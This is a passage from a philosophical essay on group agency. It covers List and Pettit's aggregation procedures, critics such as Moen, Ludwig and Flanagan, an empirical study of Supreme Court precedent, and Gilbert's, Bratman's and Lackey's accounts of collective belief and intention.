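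|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the council votes on the flood and then on the conditional, it accepts both and must conclude that the bridge will collapse. If it votes on the flood and then on the collapse, it expects a flood but no collapse, so it must reject the conditional. If it votes on the collapse and then on the conditional, it must conclude that there will be no flood. The other three orders give the same results, because the outcome depends only on which question comes last, and the council's answer to that question always goes against the majority view on it.

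In each case the council ends up with the same opinions as one of its members. With the three reasons for the pay sacrifice, the order of voting can also determine whether any employee shares all the company's opinions. If the company votes on the sacrifice last, it adopts the sacrifice even though every employee rejects it. If it votes on the sacrifice first, everyone votes it down, and the company must later reject whichever reason comes last. If the last reason is that the loss is bearable, the company ends up agreeing with employee C on everything.

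Whoever sets the agenda therefore has a good deal of power. A council member who wants to close the bridge should make sure the vote on the collapse comes last. Often, though, nobody chooses the order. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose earlier promises on taxes and defense affect a later decision about other spending. If the party keeps those promises, its program will depend partly on which issues came up first.

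### Dividing the reasons among specialists

So far every member has voted on every reason. In the distributed premise-based procedure, which List and Pettit discuss in *Group Agency*, different members settle different reasons. Suppose a medicines agency approves a drug if it is pure, effective and safe. A chemist decides whether it is pure, a statistician decides from the trials whether it is effective, and a toxicologist decides whether it is safe. If all three say yes, a clerk issues the license.

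The agency can judge that the drug deserves approval even if nobody there has reached that judgment. The chemist, for example, may know nothing about the trials and have no opinion on approval. In that case nobody at the agency supports or opposes its judgment, whereas the three employees all considered the pay sacrifice and rejected it. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't apply directly to such a group, since it assumes that members have an opinion on every question. The agency also departs from anonymity and systematicity, because the chemist alone decides whether the drug is pure and has no say on whether it is safe.

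Letting specialists decide the questions in their own fields can also produce a verdict that all of them reject. Suppose only purity and effectiveness matter. The chemist thinks the drug is pure but doubts that it works, while the statistician thinks it works but suspects that it is impure. Both would refuse the license, yet the agency grants it because it follows each specialist on their own question. Majority voting on the reasons can produce a verdict that every voter rejects only if there are at least three reasons. Here two are enough, because neither specialist votes on the other's question.

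Organizations and AI systems with specialized components have good reason to use this procedure, because it can be more accurate than having every member vote on every reason. Suppose three generalists are each right about a given reason 60 percent of the time, independently of one another. A majority of them will be right on all three reasons only about 27 percent of the time. If three specialists, each judging one reason independently, are right 90 percent of the time, they will all be right about 73 percent of the time.

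Someone or something must still combine the answers. The clerk knows what the agency has decided and so represents its judgment, though she may have no view on the drug. If a program issues the licenses, the program represents the agency's judgment instead.

### Repairing the inconsistency together

The procedures described so far can run without anyone noticing a conflict. *Group Agency* also describes a straw-vote procedure, in which members take a provisional vote on each question and check the result against what the group already accepts. If they find an inconsistency, they discuss which judgment to give up, then vote again.

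In the village council's straw votes, a majority expects a flood, a majority accepts that a flood would make the bridge collapse, and a majority expects the bridge to hold. When the secretary points out that these judgments can't all be right, the members have three possible repairs, each matching the opinions of exactly one of them. Another vote on the same questions won't help, so the council needs some other basis for choosing. The members might decide that the engineers' report makes the conditional the most reliable of the three judgments. Or they might decide that wrongly trusting the bridge would be worse than wrongly closing it, and plan for a collapse that two of the three don't expect.

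The employees can resolve the conflict in four ways. They can give up any one of the three reasons, which would match one employee's opinions, or they can adopt the sacrifice, which would match nobody's. Yet the sacrifice is a natural compromise, because A would have to give way on two questions to accept it, the same number as to accept B's or C's opinions. If none of them can persuade the others of an objection, they might knowingly settle on a decision that each thinks is wrong.

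If that happens, all three represent the company's judgment and none endorses it, though none will be surprised by it. Discussion may also change their minds. If A persuades B and C that the safety measure is useless, all three will keep their raise and agree with the company's reason for that decision. So the straw-vote procedure can leave a gap between the group's judgments and its members' judgments, but it doesn't have to, and the initial votes don't determine which outcome the group will reach.

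### How group judgments depend on members

Group attitudes supervene on members' attitudes if the group's attitudes can't differ unless something about the members differs. In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that for a rational group this dependence must be "setwise", which philosophers also call holistic supervenience. The group's judgment on any one proposition depends on its members' whole sets of judgments across many propositions, so the court's judgment on liability may depend on more than the judges' opinions about liability.

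One trustee's new doubt about the project's originality was enough to reverse the foundation's judgment on the grant, although every trustee opposed the grant throughout. Given the procedure, the trustees' opinions on all the questions, not just on the grant, determine what the foundation judges.

Some rational groups can judge each proposition using only their members' judgments on that proposition. A group ruled by a dictator does this by adopting her judgments. Unanimity rules that leave questions open also allow it, as does majority voting among aligned members. It fails for groups that want definite answers whatever their members' opinions, but don't want to put one person in charge or treat "no" as the default.

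The members' opinions may also be too narrow a basis for determining what the group thinks. Two village councils could start with the same set of opinions among their members and still disagree about the bridge because one voted on the flood first and the other on the collapse. Two groups that take straw votes could also start from the same opinions and resolve the inconsistency differently. *Group Agency and Supervenience* uses the broader word "contributions", which can include the order in which members voted and how they agreed to settle a conflict. The claim that members' contributions determine the group's attitudes is easier to defend but less informative, since it leaves open which facts about the members matter. List and Pettit value it because it makes group agency "nothing mysterious", since nothing beyond what the members contribute under the group's procedure is needed to settle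 what the group thinks. Even the medicines agency fits this description, since its specialists' separate findings determine whether it approves a drug that none of them has judged as a whole.

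## Whether such verdicts make the group an agent in its own right

The employees' company adopts a pay sacrifice that all three employees reject, and they lose their raise. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the company itself judged anything. Group-agent realists, such as List and Pettit, hold that some groups literally have beliefs and goals, and that we can't properly explain what these groups do without mentioning those beliefs and goals. Eliminativists hold that only the members have attitudes, and that "the company judged" is at best convenient shorthand. Both sides accept that a group consists of nothing more than its members and the way they are organized.

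### The realist argument

If a group's judgments always matched those of most of its members, a description of the members would be enough. Realists therefore build their argument on the cases in which the match breaks down:

1. A group that acts over a long period must give definite and consistent answers to connected questions.
2. Short of dictatorship, no rule that settles each question by the members' opinions on that question guarantees such answers.
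3. The group therefore needs some way to correct conflicts between majorities, and its judgments depend on this correction as well as on its members' opinions. In this sense, it controls its own attitudes.
4. Because the group controls its own attitudes, nobody can explain or predict what it does from its members' attitudes alone. An observer has to treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals.
5. If treating something as an agent is the best way to explain and predict what it does, then it is an agent.

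Step 5 comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. His favorite example is a chess computer. A decent player can often guess its next move by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, whereas figuring out the move from the circuits would take an enormous amount of work. Knowing the hardware helps mainly when something breaks. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* gives the example of water spilled on a keyboard, where only someone who knows about the spill can predict that the L key won't work.

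Critics reject different steps. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects step 1 because he thinks groups can act without the consistency we expect of a person. Alexander and Morley doubt that the theorem behind step 2 applies to real groups. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, rejects step 3, arguing that members keep control by voting strategically. Kirk Ludwig rejects step 4 because he thinks facts about individuals explain everything that groups do. Even realists disagree about step 5. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, notes that List now considers successfully predicting a group this way to be good evidence that it is an agent, but not proof.

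### Voting for the result one wants

Moen's main example is a university committee that will give a junior academic tenure if and only if they are both a good researcher and a good teacher. The committee votes on each condition and derives its decision from the results.

| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's opinion | Yes | No | No |
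| C's opinion | No | Yes | No |
| Result if all vote honestly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result if B and C vote "no" on both | No | No | No |

If everyone votes honestly, the candidate gets tenure even though B and C are opposed. Moen assumes the members know how the others will vote. B admires the candidate's research but cares more about refusing tenure, so B votes that the research is poor. C already thinks it is poor and votes that way, so the candidate is refused tenure. C could also have blocked tenure by voting that the teaching is poor.

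If the committee had voted directly on tenure, B and C could have refused it without lying. So when they care most about the outcome, the candidate fails under either procedure. Moen argues that when they care most about the reasons, the candidate succeeds under either procedure. B and C vote honestly on the reasons, and in a direct vote they support tenure because they want the committee to endorse the reason that each of them accepts. In each case the members' preferences determine the result, and the group's method of correcting conflicts makes no difference.

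The argument about reasons is weaker than the argument about outcomes. To get the committee to recognize the research, B has to let it praise teaching that B thinks is bad. Suppose B cares more about the committee being right about the teaching, and C cares more about it being right about the research. Both would then vote honestly under either procedure. In a direct vote, they would both oppose tenure and the candidate would fail, but in a vote on the reasons the candidate would succeed, so the procedure does matter in that case.

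Franz Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that any reasonable rule for judging connected questions lets members manipulate the result by lying, unless it makes one person a dictator. But such a rule does no harm if no member wants to manipulate it, so List and Pettit look for ways to make honesty attractive.

A group could fit its procedure to what its members care about, by having them vote on the reasons if they care about the reasons and directly on the outcome if they care about the outcome. Moen replies that the members' preferences would still determine the result. Also, no acceptable rule works if different members care about different questions.

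List and Pettit also suggest a culture in which colleagues approve of honest voting and disapprove of tactical voting. Moen thinks this could work only if members knew one another's real opinions, wanted one another's approval and received it for being honest. The last condition is doubtful in the tenure case, because C also wanted the candidate to fail and so is unlikely to reproach B for the lie that led to that result.

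Moen grants that if members preferred honesty for its own sake, the group's attitudes would depend on its procedure, and we would have to treat it as an agent. His objection therefore rests on a claim about how people behave. That claim is plausible for a small committee whose members know one another's views and care about the result, but less so for the medicines agency, whose chemist may have no opinion on whether the drug deserves approval and so no reason to lie about its purity. Justice Kennedy's vote in *Fulminante* also fits the objection poorly, since he deferred to his colleagues even though this defeated the outcome that his own answers supported.

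Moen identifies the agenda as a second source of individual control. If B sets the tenure committee's agenda and lists only the final question, the candidate fails. If B also lists the reasons and has the committee decide by them, an honest committee grants tenure. Moen concludes that we can understand the outcome as the agenda setter's construction. This conclusion is fair when somebody chose the agenda with the outcome in mind. But when a party's earlier promises limit its later choices, individual decisions may explain the party's final position even though no individual controlled that outcome.

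### A party that denies what all its members believe

Strategic voting can prevent a verdict that every member rejects, but it can also produce one. In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. They agree that the party should support cutting emissions if this is true and the cuts would neither harm the economy nor intolerably restrict liberty. B thinks the cuts would harm the economy, and C thinks they would restrict liberty too much. In an honest vote, each objection would lose two to one, and the party would support the cuts.

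B and C don't know how the others will vote, so to be safe they vote against all three reasons, including the one about global warming. The party therefore denies, by two votes to one, that emissions cause global warming, even though all three members believe they do. With better information, B could have blocked the policy just by siding with C on liberty, and the party would not have needed to deny the science.

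Moen takes this as a further reason not to treat groups as agents. An agent's beliefs should generally respond to the evidence, and List and Pettit describe members as their group's "eyes and ears". We can often explain a person's false belief by pointing out that the evidence was misleading or hard to get. But here the evidence was plain, and every member had accepted it. We understand the party's error only when we learn why B and C voted as they did.

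However, people also deny plain facts when admitting them would commit them to something unwelcome. An observer who knew only that the party was hostile to environmental regulation might well have predicted its denial. Whether the party believes its denial or merely issued it depends on what it does next. If its treasurer keeps insuring the seaside headquarters against rising water, with the party's approval, the party doesn't seem to believe its own resolution.

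### Explaining the group through its members

Ludwig tries to show that claims about groups can be restated as claims about individuals. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, an empirical study of the U.S. Supreme Court, summarizes his account. On this account, when a board closes a factory, there is a single event, the closing, and every board member is an agent of it. The members may have disagreed beforehand, but each had a conditional intention to support the closing if the majority voted for it. Once the majority does so, they all intend the same thing, and there is no need to posit a further intention belonging to the board.

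The same account can cover the pay sacrifice if the condition is different. Each employee intends to give up the raise if the votes on the reasons imply it. They all think the sacrifice is a mistake but go along with it, much as the foundation's secretary did with the grant.

Ludwig's account explains a group's intentions more easily than its beliefs. No employee judges, even conditionally, that the sacrifice is worthwhile. Ludwig can reply that the company doesn't judge this either, and that its members have only agreed to act as if it were true. He holds that an organization needs few attitudes, so a committee's mind may be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". This is plausible for a committee that meets once, but harder to accept for a court that must make each decision consistent with its earlier ones.

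Alexander and Morley reach a similar view by studying how a powerful international regulatory board arrives at its judgments. They argue that a group can violate each of the conditions in List and Pettit's theorem in ways that are easy to explain at the level of individuals, and they deny that groups in general ought to meet the conditions. The ease of explaining the violations counts against realism, because it suggests that a group that looks like an agent in its own right may turn out not to be one. The violations alone would not count against it, since the theorem implies that every group must violate at least one condition. Alexander and Morley conclude that group agency may take several forms, so evidence about one board can't settle the question for every company and court.

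Pettit holds that a collection of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason together. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, objects that it is hard to see how the collection could take this step unless it were already an agent. List and Pettit can answer that the individuals take it. On their view, as Moen describes it, a group agent begins to exist when each member intends to set up and run a system that can form attitudes of its own. The founders of a company, for example, can agree to be bound by votes on reasons before the company has judged anything. This answer avoids the circularity, but it also credits individuals with the method by which the group later corrects itself.

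### Pettit's case against calling groups fictions

A critic can find it useful to talk about what a company wants and still regard such talk as a fiction, like talk of Mother Nature. In a 2014 article, Pettit distinguished three versions of this view and rejected them all for suitably organized groups. Moen describes the exchange and defends the view that such talk is a fiction.

On the first version, a group's attitude is a figure of speech. The legal philosopher John Austin spoke of groups as persons only for the sake of brevity, and Quinton called such talk metaphorical. Pettit agrees that we speak only figuratively when we say the bond market is nervous, but he thinks a company is different because its spokespeople have the authority to commit it. A commentator who misjudged the market can later explain that she misread it, but a company spokeswoman who announces a merger can't later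 explain that she misread the company's mind.

The second version comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group speaks only through an authorized person or assembly, and that the majority speaks for an assembly. Pettit answers that majority judgments may contradict one another, as they do among the judges in the contract case.

Scholars of international relations often use the third version. Their models may treat two states as players, each deciding how much to spend on defense based on what it expects the other to do, without implying that a state really has expectations. Pettit replies with the claim in step 5 above, that a group's agency is not fictional if treating the group as an agent reliably predicts what it does.

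Moen thinks this isn't enough, because we should ascribe no more mentality to a thing than we need to explain its behavior. List and Pettit accept this principle, but argue that we need the group level because we can't understand a group by looking at its members, just as we can't understand a person by looking at her neurons. Moen answers that committee members, unlike neurons, form strategies in response to one another.

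This difference is real and explains why we learn so much about a tenure decision from the motives of the people who voted. But it doesn't show that the members are always the best guide. A foundation that has funded cheap and original projects for ten years will probably fund them next year, and we can predict this without knowing which trustees will have retired by then. If prediction is the test, the answer may vary between groups, and even between questions about the same group.

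### Acting without being consistent

Flanagan accepts that groups act but denies that they are rational in the way individuals are. He thinks List and Pettit's argument depends on the unstated assumption that we can find out what a group intends without using a rule that connects its intention to its members' attitudes. A person can tell us what she intends, so we can find out without knowing anything about her brain. But a group can speak only through an individual, who must first learn what the group decided. Flanagan concludes that we can identify a group's intention only by applying a rule, such as majority rule, to its members' attitudes. No acceptable rule always gives the group intentions that fit its beliefs, so some group intentions are not rational.

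Flanagan's main evidence is that people readily ascribe decisions to courts whose majorities contradict one another. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law allowing residents of Washington, D.C., to sue people from other places in federal court, but for two different reasons, neither of which had majority support. Justice Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Nobody doubted that the Court had upheld the law. People are less willing to ascribe an intention to a group whose majority preferences are circular, as in Condorcet's example. He therefore suggests that a group's intentions need to meet only a few minimal conditions, such as avoiding circular preferences.

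The claim about how we identify a group's intentions is open to question. We ascribe beliefs and desires to cats, which can't tell us about them. Flanagan accepts that behavior can reveal an attitude such as anger, but not that it can reveal a decision to ban a drug. Yet a rival who sees a company buy land, order machinery and hire engineers can tell that it plans to build a factory, even without knowing how the board votes. The rival must know that the people signing the contracts are acting for the company, but that is much less than knowing how the company makes decisions.

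The disagreement is also partly about the word "reducible". Flanagan counts a group's attitude as reducible if any rule determines it from the members' attitudes. The company's acceptance of the pay sacrifice is reducible in this sense, because it follows from the votes on the reasons. List and Pettit consider it clearly irreducible, because no employee accepts the sacrifice and the majority view on it doesn't predict the company's.

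Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, regard courts as agents but accept this kind of conflict within them. They point out that many courts publish their judges' separate opinions, so a case can have a definite winner while some of its legal questions remain open. In the Canadian case *R. v. Parranto*, nine judges produced four opinions, three of which supported the same outcome, but none had majority support. Such a court keeps both the votes on the issues and the vote on the outcome, whereas the company must give one up when it decides whether to pay the raise. If this is right, step 1 of the realist argument is too strong, but courts may still be agents.

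### How later judges treat a divided court

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tries to test realism with evidence from the law. Judges are supposed to follow earlier decisions, so they have to say what the earlier court decided. The study assumes that if judges thought of the Supreme Court as a rational agent with a mind of its own, they would credit it with a complete set of reasons even when its members had not agreed on one. They would then give as much weight to a reason that only a minority of justices accepted as to the majority position it supported. If they thought only of the individual justices, they would give more weight to the majority position.

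The test required cases like *Tidewater*, in which a majority agrees on a point of law but splits over the grounds for it. An existing list of 146 conflicts between the Court's reasons and its judgments, covering 1946 to 2010, contained five such cases. A search with OpenAI's o3 model proposed 24 cases, of which 15 passed a manual check. Four of those were already among the five, so the total was 16. Two were too recent for the citation database, which left 14. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified each later citation as positive, negative or neutral. For each case, the study compared the average treatment of the majority's position with that of the two minority grounds for it, excluding neutral citations.

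| Majority position compared with | Treated better | Tied | Treated worse | Median difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground given in the plurality opinion | 9 cases | 2 | 3 | 0.034 |
| Ground given in the concurrence | 11 cases | 1 | 2 | 0.030 |

The plurality opinion announces the Court's judgment, and the concurrence reaches the same result for another reason. Both comparisons favor the majority position on a test that accounts for the size of each difference, with one-sided *p*-values of about 0.04 and 0.01. A simpler test that only counts cases gives 0.07 for the first comparison, which does not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. The majority position did better than both grounds in only seven of the 14 cases.

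These differences are small. If a positive citation counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, a gap of 0.034 means the share of positive citations was less than two percentage points higher. The sample is also small, and in one case, *Shady Grove v. Allstate*, the plurality's ground scored 0.2 higher than the majority position.

The study concludes that legal practice follows "an individualistic logic, not a collectivist one". But judges would have a reason to favor majority positions whatever they thought about group minds. According to Rich and Knowlton, the Supreme Court has held that when no set of reasons has majority support, later courts can treat the statements a majority clearly agrees on as its ruling. Judges who follow that instruction will produce the pattern the study found. An individualist might answer that the instruction already treats the Court as a collection of votes.

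It is also doubtful that realism predicts equal treatment. List and Pettit say that a group holds the judgments its procedure produces, and no procedure they recommend would attribute to the Court a reason that most of the justices rejected. If the Court had followed a premise-based procedure in a case like *Tidewater*, it would have rejected both grounds and struck the law down. The justices instead voted on the outcome and did not resolve the conflict between their reasons. The study therefore gives some evidence about how lawyers read divided decisions, but little about groups that correct their inconsistencies, which are the groups the realist argument is about.

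### The verdict without the group agent

The employees go without their raise whether or not realism about group agents is true. Moen accepts that a group may have to adopt judgments that few or perhaps none of its members hold, and denies only that the group controls how it forms them. A realist would say that the payroll clerk withheld the raise because the company had decided to, and an eliminativist would say that she did so because the vote came out a certain way. Either way, a conclusion that every employee rejects determines what the clerk does.

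An eliminativist may be able to accept that a group itself can be to blame, though realism might seem to matter more in such cases. Suppose the protective equipment turns out to be worthless, as employee A had said it would. A voted against it, while B and C trusted the equipment but opposed the sacrifice for other reasons. Pettit and others argue that in cases like this the blame we can fairly assign to the members may be less than the total, so the group itself must bear some of it. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen doesn't deny that we may be right to hold some groups responsible, either instead of their members or along with them.

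## Positions a group takes by agreement without its members believing them

The employees in Pettit's example end up with a decision they all reject because their company follows their votes on the reasons. A much simpler way for a group to arrive at a view that no member holds is for its members to agree to it out of politeness or because they want to go home.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert often uses the example of a club that meets to discuss poetry. Suppose three members, Ann, Bill and Cora, read a poem aloud. Ann says the last line is moving because she doesn't want to seem cold. Bill says "Yes, very" because he usually defers to Ann. Cora agrees because it is late. None of them found the line moving, but if a latecomer asks what the club made of the poem, Ann can answer, "We thought the last line was moving."

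Gilbert's *Modelling collective belief* (1987) argues that such an answer can be literally true, because in ordinary speech a group's belief is a view its members have jointly accepted, whatever most of them think. Aguisoul objects that in the examples philosophers give of group beliefs without believers, the majority does hold the group's belief. That may be true of many actual committees, since people who argue for a position often believe it. But the poetry club has no such majority, so anyone who makes this objection must deny that Ann's answer is true.

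### How the commitment forms

Gilbert explains the club's view by a joint commitment, which several people make together and none of them can cancel alone. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, contrast this with a personal commitment. If Jake decides to go to the store, he commits himself to going, and he can end the commitment by changing his mind. A joint commitment forms and works as follows:

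1. Each person openly expresses readiness to commit all of them to a view. Ann does this by proposing that the line is moving, and Bill and Cora do it by agreeing.
2. Once they have all done so, and all know that they have, the commitment binds them.
3. Each must then help the group to act, as far as possible, like a single person who holds the view. Gilbert calls this believing it "as a body".
4. Each owes this to the others, who may rebuke anyone who fails to do it. Unless they have agreed otherwise, nobody can withdraw without the others' consent.

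If Cora tells the club next month that the last line was feeble, Bill can protest that they had all thought it moving. She can avoid the rebuke by saying "Personally, I found it feeble", which makes clear that she isn't speaking for the club. Some views also limit what members can do. If friends agree that smoking is bad, for example, the others have grounds for complaint when one of them lights a cigarette.

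Gilbert and Pilchman take these rebukes as evidence for the account, because if Ann, Bill and Cora had each merely happened to like the line, none of them would owe it to the others to keep praising it. They add that members often come to believe what they have agreed to say, though the account does not require this.

### Intending what nobody personally intends

The same account covers plans. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, imagines that Ned and Olive have agreed to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, Ned finds the climb too hard and decides to go only halfway. Olive has also decided not to go to the top. Before either tells the other, they meet Pam, who asks how far they are going, and Olive replies that they intend to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's reply is true, because their joint commitment stands until they end it together.

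This shared intention is unlikely to get them up the hill. It may explain why each feels awkward about stopping, but anyone who knew their private decisions would predict that they will turn back. A group is more likely to achieve a goal that no member personally has if the members intend the separate steps, and Gilbert expects them to do so. For example, if two people have agreed to paint a room and one has agreed to buy the paint, he will form an intention to start the car. He can do this because he owes it to his partner, even if he no longer cares whether the room gets painted.

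Michael Bratman's account leaves less room for this kind of gap, because it builds shared intentions out of personal ones. In its 1993 version, as Gilbert restates it, you and I intend to paint a house together if and only if three conditions hold:

1. Each of us intends that we paint it.
2. Each of us intends that we do so because we both have that intention, and by way of detailed plans that fit together.
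3. All this is common knowledge between us.

You and I share an intention to paint the house only if each of us intends that we paint it. I may prefer red paint and you blue, as long as we both intend to settle on a plan we can carry out together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* adds that our deeper motives needn't match either, so I may be painting for the money while you want to annoy a neighbor. On this account, Ned and Olive stopped sharing an intention to reach the top as soon as one of them privately gave it up.

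*A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, a lecture by Bratman, argues that people's ability to plan their own activities, with a few further elements, is enough to explain how small groups act together. Gilbert replies that personal intentions can't explain why people need one another's consent to withdraw. Suppose Queenie and Rom are walking to town to shop, and halfway there Queenie says she is going no further. Rom can object that she can't just decide that. Anyone can drop a personal intention at will, so if their shared intention consisted of personal ones, Queenie could withdraw without Rom's consent.

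Bratman thinks that obligations often accompany shared intentions, for instance because people have made promises, but are not part of what a shared intention is. His example is two singers who enjoy performing duets while each openly reserves the right to stop. Gilbert answers that the singers have made a side agreement to act as if they had no obligations to each other. Bratman also considers someone who agrees to a tennis match only because the other player has threatened to blow up his house. Bratman thinks the other player is not entitled to the match, whereas Gilbert thinks the victim does owe him a game, though the victim may have excellent reasons not to turn up. People who don't share her intuition about this strange sort of debt will probably find Bratman's account more natural.

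Bratman's account is also better for predicting what people will do, because it ties a shared intention to mental states that move each of them to act, while Gilbert's is better for explaining what they may demand of one another. The two accounts are at least partly compatible, since Bratman allows that his conditions may be sufficient for a shared intention but not necessary.

### Acting as a member and acting privately

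The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela distinguished two ways of holding an attitude or acting on it. In the "we-mode", people think and act as group members, treating the group's goals and views as reasons because the group has adopted them. In the "I-mode", they think and act as private persons, even if one of their private aims is to help the group. *Mind the Economy/Justice 162*, a column in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives the example of a committee member who says that the committee considers Mario Rossi the best candidate but that he personally has doubts. In Tuomela's terms, he isn't contradicting himself, because he accepts the choice in the we-mode and doubts it in the I-mode.

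In Tuomela's account, some members can also decide the group's view for the rest. A government's ministers may decide its position on a treaty, and its diplomats must then work from that position even though they had no part in choosing it.

On this account, the claim that no member of the committee favors Rossi is ambiguous, because every member may favor him as a committee member while none favors him privately. Like the foundation's secretary, the members can all work to get Rossi appointed without endorsing him.

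### Belief or acceptance

Some philosophers agree that groups make commitments of this kind but deny that the results are beliefs. Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, argues that a group adopts such a position as a means to its goals, and so only accepts it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined accepting a claim as adopting a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not one feels that it is true. A lawyer, for example, may believe that his client is guilty but not accept this when he prepares his closing argument. Gilbert and Pilchman list six contrasts that critics like Wray typically draw:

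| Belief | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| Nobody can form one at will | People choose what to accept |
| Aims at truth | Aims at usefulness |
| Responds to evidence | Responds to practical goals |
| Should fit with one's other beliefs | Need not fit with them |
| Stays the same across contexts | May change with the context |
| Comes in degrees | Is all or nothing |

By these tests, the poetry club's view looks more like acceptance than belief. Cora agreed because it was late, which is not evidence about the poem. Wray warns that if we call such positions beliefs, groups will often seem irrational, because they will change their beliefs for irrelevant reasons. Kocourek adds that people can commit themselves to doing something, but it is hard to see how they could commit themselves to believing or feeling it.

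Gilbert and Pilchman reply that a group can hold a view it hasn't chosen. Suppose six strangers are sitting in a train compartment. One says it is far too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. They now have a collective view, but no group existed beforehand to choose it, because the agreement itself made them a group. If whoever accepts a view must choose to accept it, their view isn't acceptance. A critic could answer that the group formed and made its choice in the same moment.

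Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that the strangers have a belief. Raul Hakli, one of the critics, argues that groups can form their views at will, which individuals can't do with beliefs. Suppose a couple, Fran and Trudy, decide they need to believe their future is bright. Gilbert points out that this decision doesn't yet give them the belief. One of them must still say that their future is bright and the other must agree, and something might interrupt them first. Hakli answers that they need nothing special to take that further step.

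Another reply is that groups themselves seem to distinguish believing from accepting. As Il Sole 24 Ore points out, a committee can accept for the sake of discussion that the town's only pub will close within a year, without believing it. If every group position were mere acceptance, it would be hard to say how this assumption differs from the committee's considered view.

*Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) attributes part of the problem to Gilbert's wording. She describes the parties as committed to doing something as a body, which makes a group's belief sound like a performance. The paper proposes instead that the parties jointly commit themselves to the claim as true. Gilbert and Pilchman suggest that a group's view may be neither belief nor acceptance as the critics define them, because both definitions come from the study of individuals.

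List's functional definition is a more useful test because it counts a state as a belief if its role is to represent how things are. If a team of doctors agrees on a diagnosis out of deference to the senior doctor but revises it when the test results come back, the diagnosis has that role, even if no doctor privately believed it at first. The poetry club's view hardly has that role, since nothing about the poem would change it.

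### A company's belief and its lie

Jennifer Lackey argues that accounts like Gilbert's can't distinguish what a group believes from what it pretends to believe. Her objection in *Group Belief* is that if a group's beliefs depend on things its members can choose to do, some clear cases of lying will count as believing. A post on the Oxford University Press blog describes her example of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors believe that smoking is highly addictive and has links to lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they openly decide on and jointly accept an official company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful to health, which the company then repeats in its advertising. Lying requires asserting something without believing it, so if joint acceptance is belief, the company believes its advertisements and isn't lying. *The Epistemology of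 Groups*, a review of Lackey's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls the objection compelling.

Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, argues that the tobacco company case doesn't decisively refute Gilbert's account. A defender of Gilbert can ask what the directors agreed to do. If they agreed only to tell the public that smoking is safe, they are jointly committed to saying so. To believe it as a body, they would have to act on it throughout the company's business. If they instead set money aside for lawsuits, like a party that denies global warming but insures its headquarters against rising water, the company believes that smoking is dangerous and is lying in its advertisements.

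This reply is weaker if the directors keep up the pretense everywhere. Suppose they agree never to mention the risks, even among themselves, and to plan as if no smoker will ever fall ill. Gilbert's account then seems to imply that the company sincerely believes smoking is harmless, although every director knows it is not. We could still blame the directors for deceiving the public, but the company itself would only have made a mistake, which is hard to accept.

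Lackey's own account avoids this result. According to *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), Lackey holds that a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members (roughly, those with authority to decide the matter) believe it, and the combined grounds for their beliefs are not substantively incoherent. On this account, the company believes that smoking is dangerous, even though the directors pretend otherwise.

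However, this account rules out every group belief that no member shares. The poetry club wouldn't believe that the last line is moving, and the employees' company wouldn't believe that the pay sacrifice is worthwhile. *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023) argues that Lackey's wider theory may also give groups a new way to escape the charge of lying, and that it makes them unusually prone to lack self-knowledge. On her account, if each director privately concluded a product was dangerous but told nobody, the company could believe the product was dangerous without anyone knowing that it did.

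### Who has to know the position

Philip Morris's copywriters can write the same advertisement whether the company believes its official position, merely accepts it or is lying, but somebody has to tell them what the position is. People who make a joint commitment directly all know what they have agreed to, because each of them agreed openly. Ann, Bill and Cora all know the club's view of the poem, so they can speak for the club and object when one of them contradicts it, even though none of them endorses that view.

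Individual members may not know their group's view if they have authorized someone else to settle it. Gilbert and Pilchman describe a group whose members agree to believe as a body whatever their leader says on certain matters. If she declares that eating meat is wrong, this becomes the group's view, even if some members haven't heard about it yet. But the leader knows what she said. If the members had instead agreed to adopt whatever a computer program printed, the group's view would be on the printout even if nobody had read it.

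A joint commitment might in principle outlast everyone's memory of it, since only the parties together can cancel it. But if Ann, Bill and Cora all forgot the evening and kept no note of it, the club's view could no longer affect what they did. The same would be true of the trustees' vote if the trustees forgot it and lost the minutes.

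## Knowledge spread across members who never combine it

Something can follow from what a group's members know even though none of them knows it. Suppose a nurse knows that a patient took a certain heart drug this morning. A pharmacist in another building knows that a common antibiotic harms anyone who has taken that drug, but she has never heard of the patient. Together they have enough information to work out that the antibiotic would harm him, but neither of them does. If a doctor who knows neither fact prescribes the antibiotic, the patient will get it.

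Logicians say the nurse and the pharmacist have distributed knowledge of the danger. Whether the hospital itself knows is less clear. Courts have had to answer a similar question about companies charged with offenses that require knowledge.

### What the members know between them

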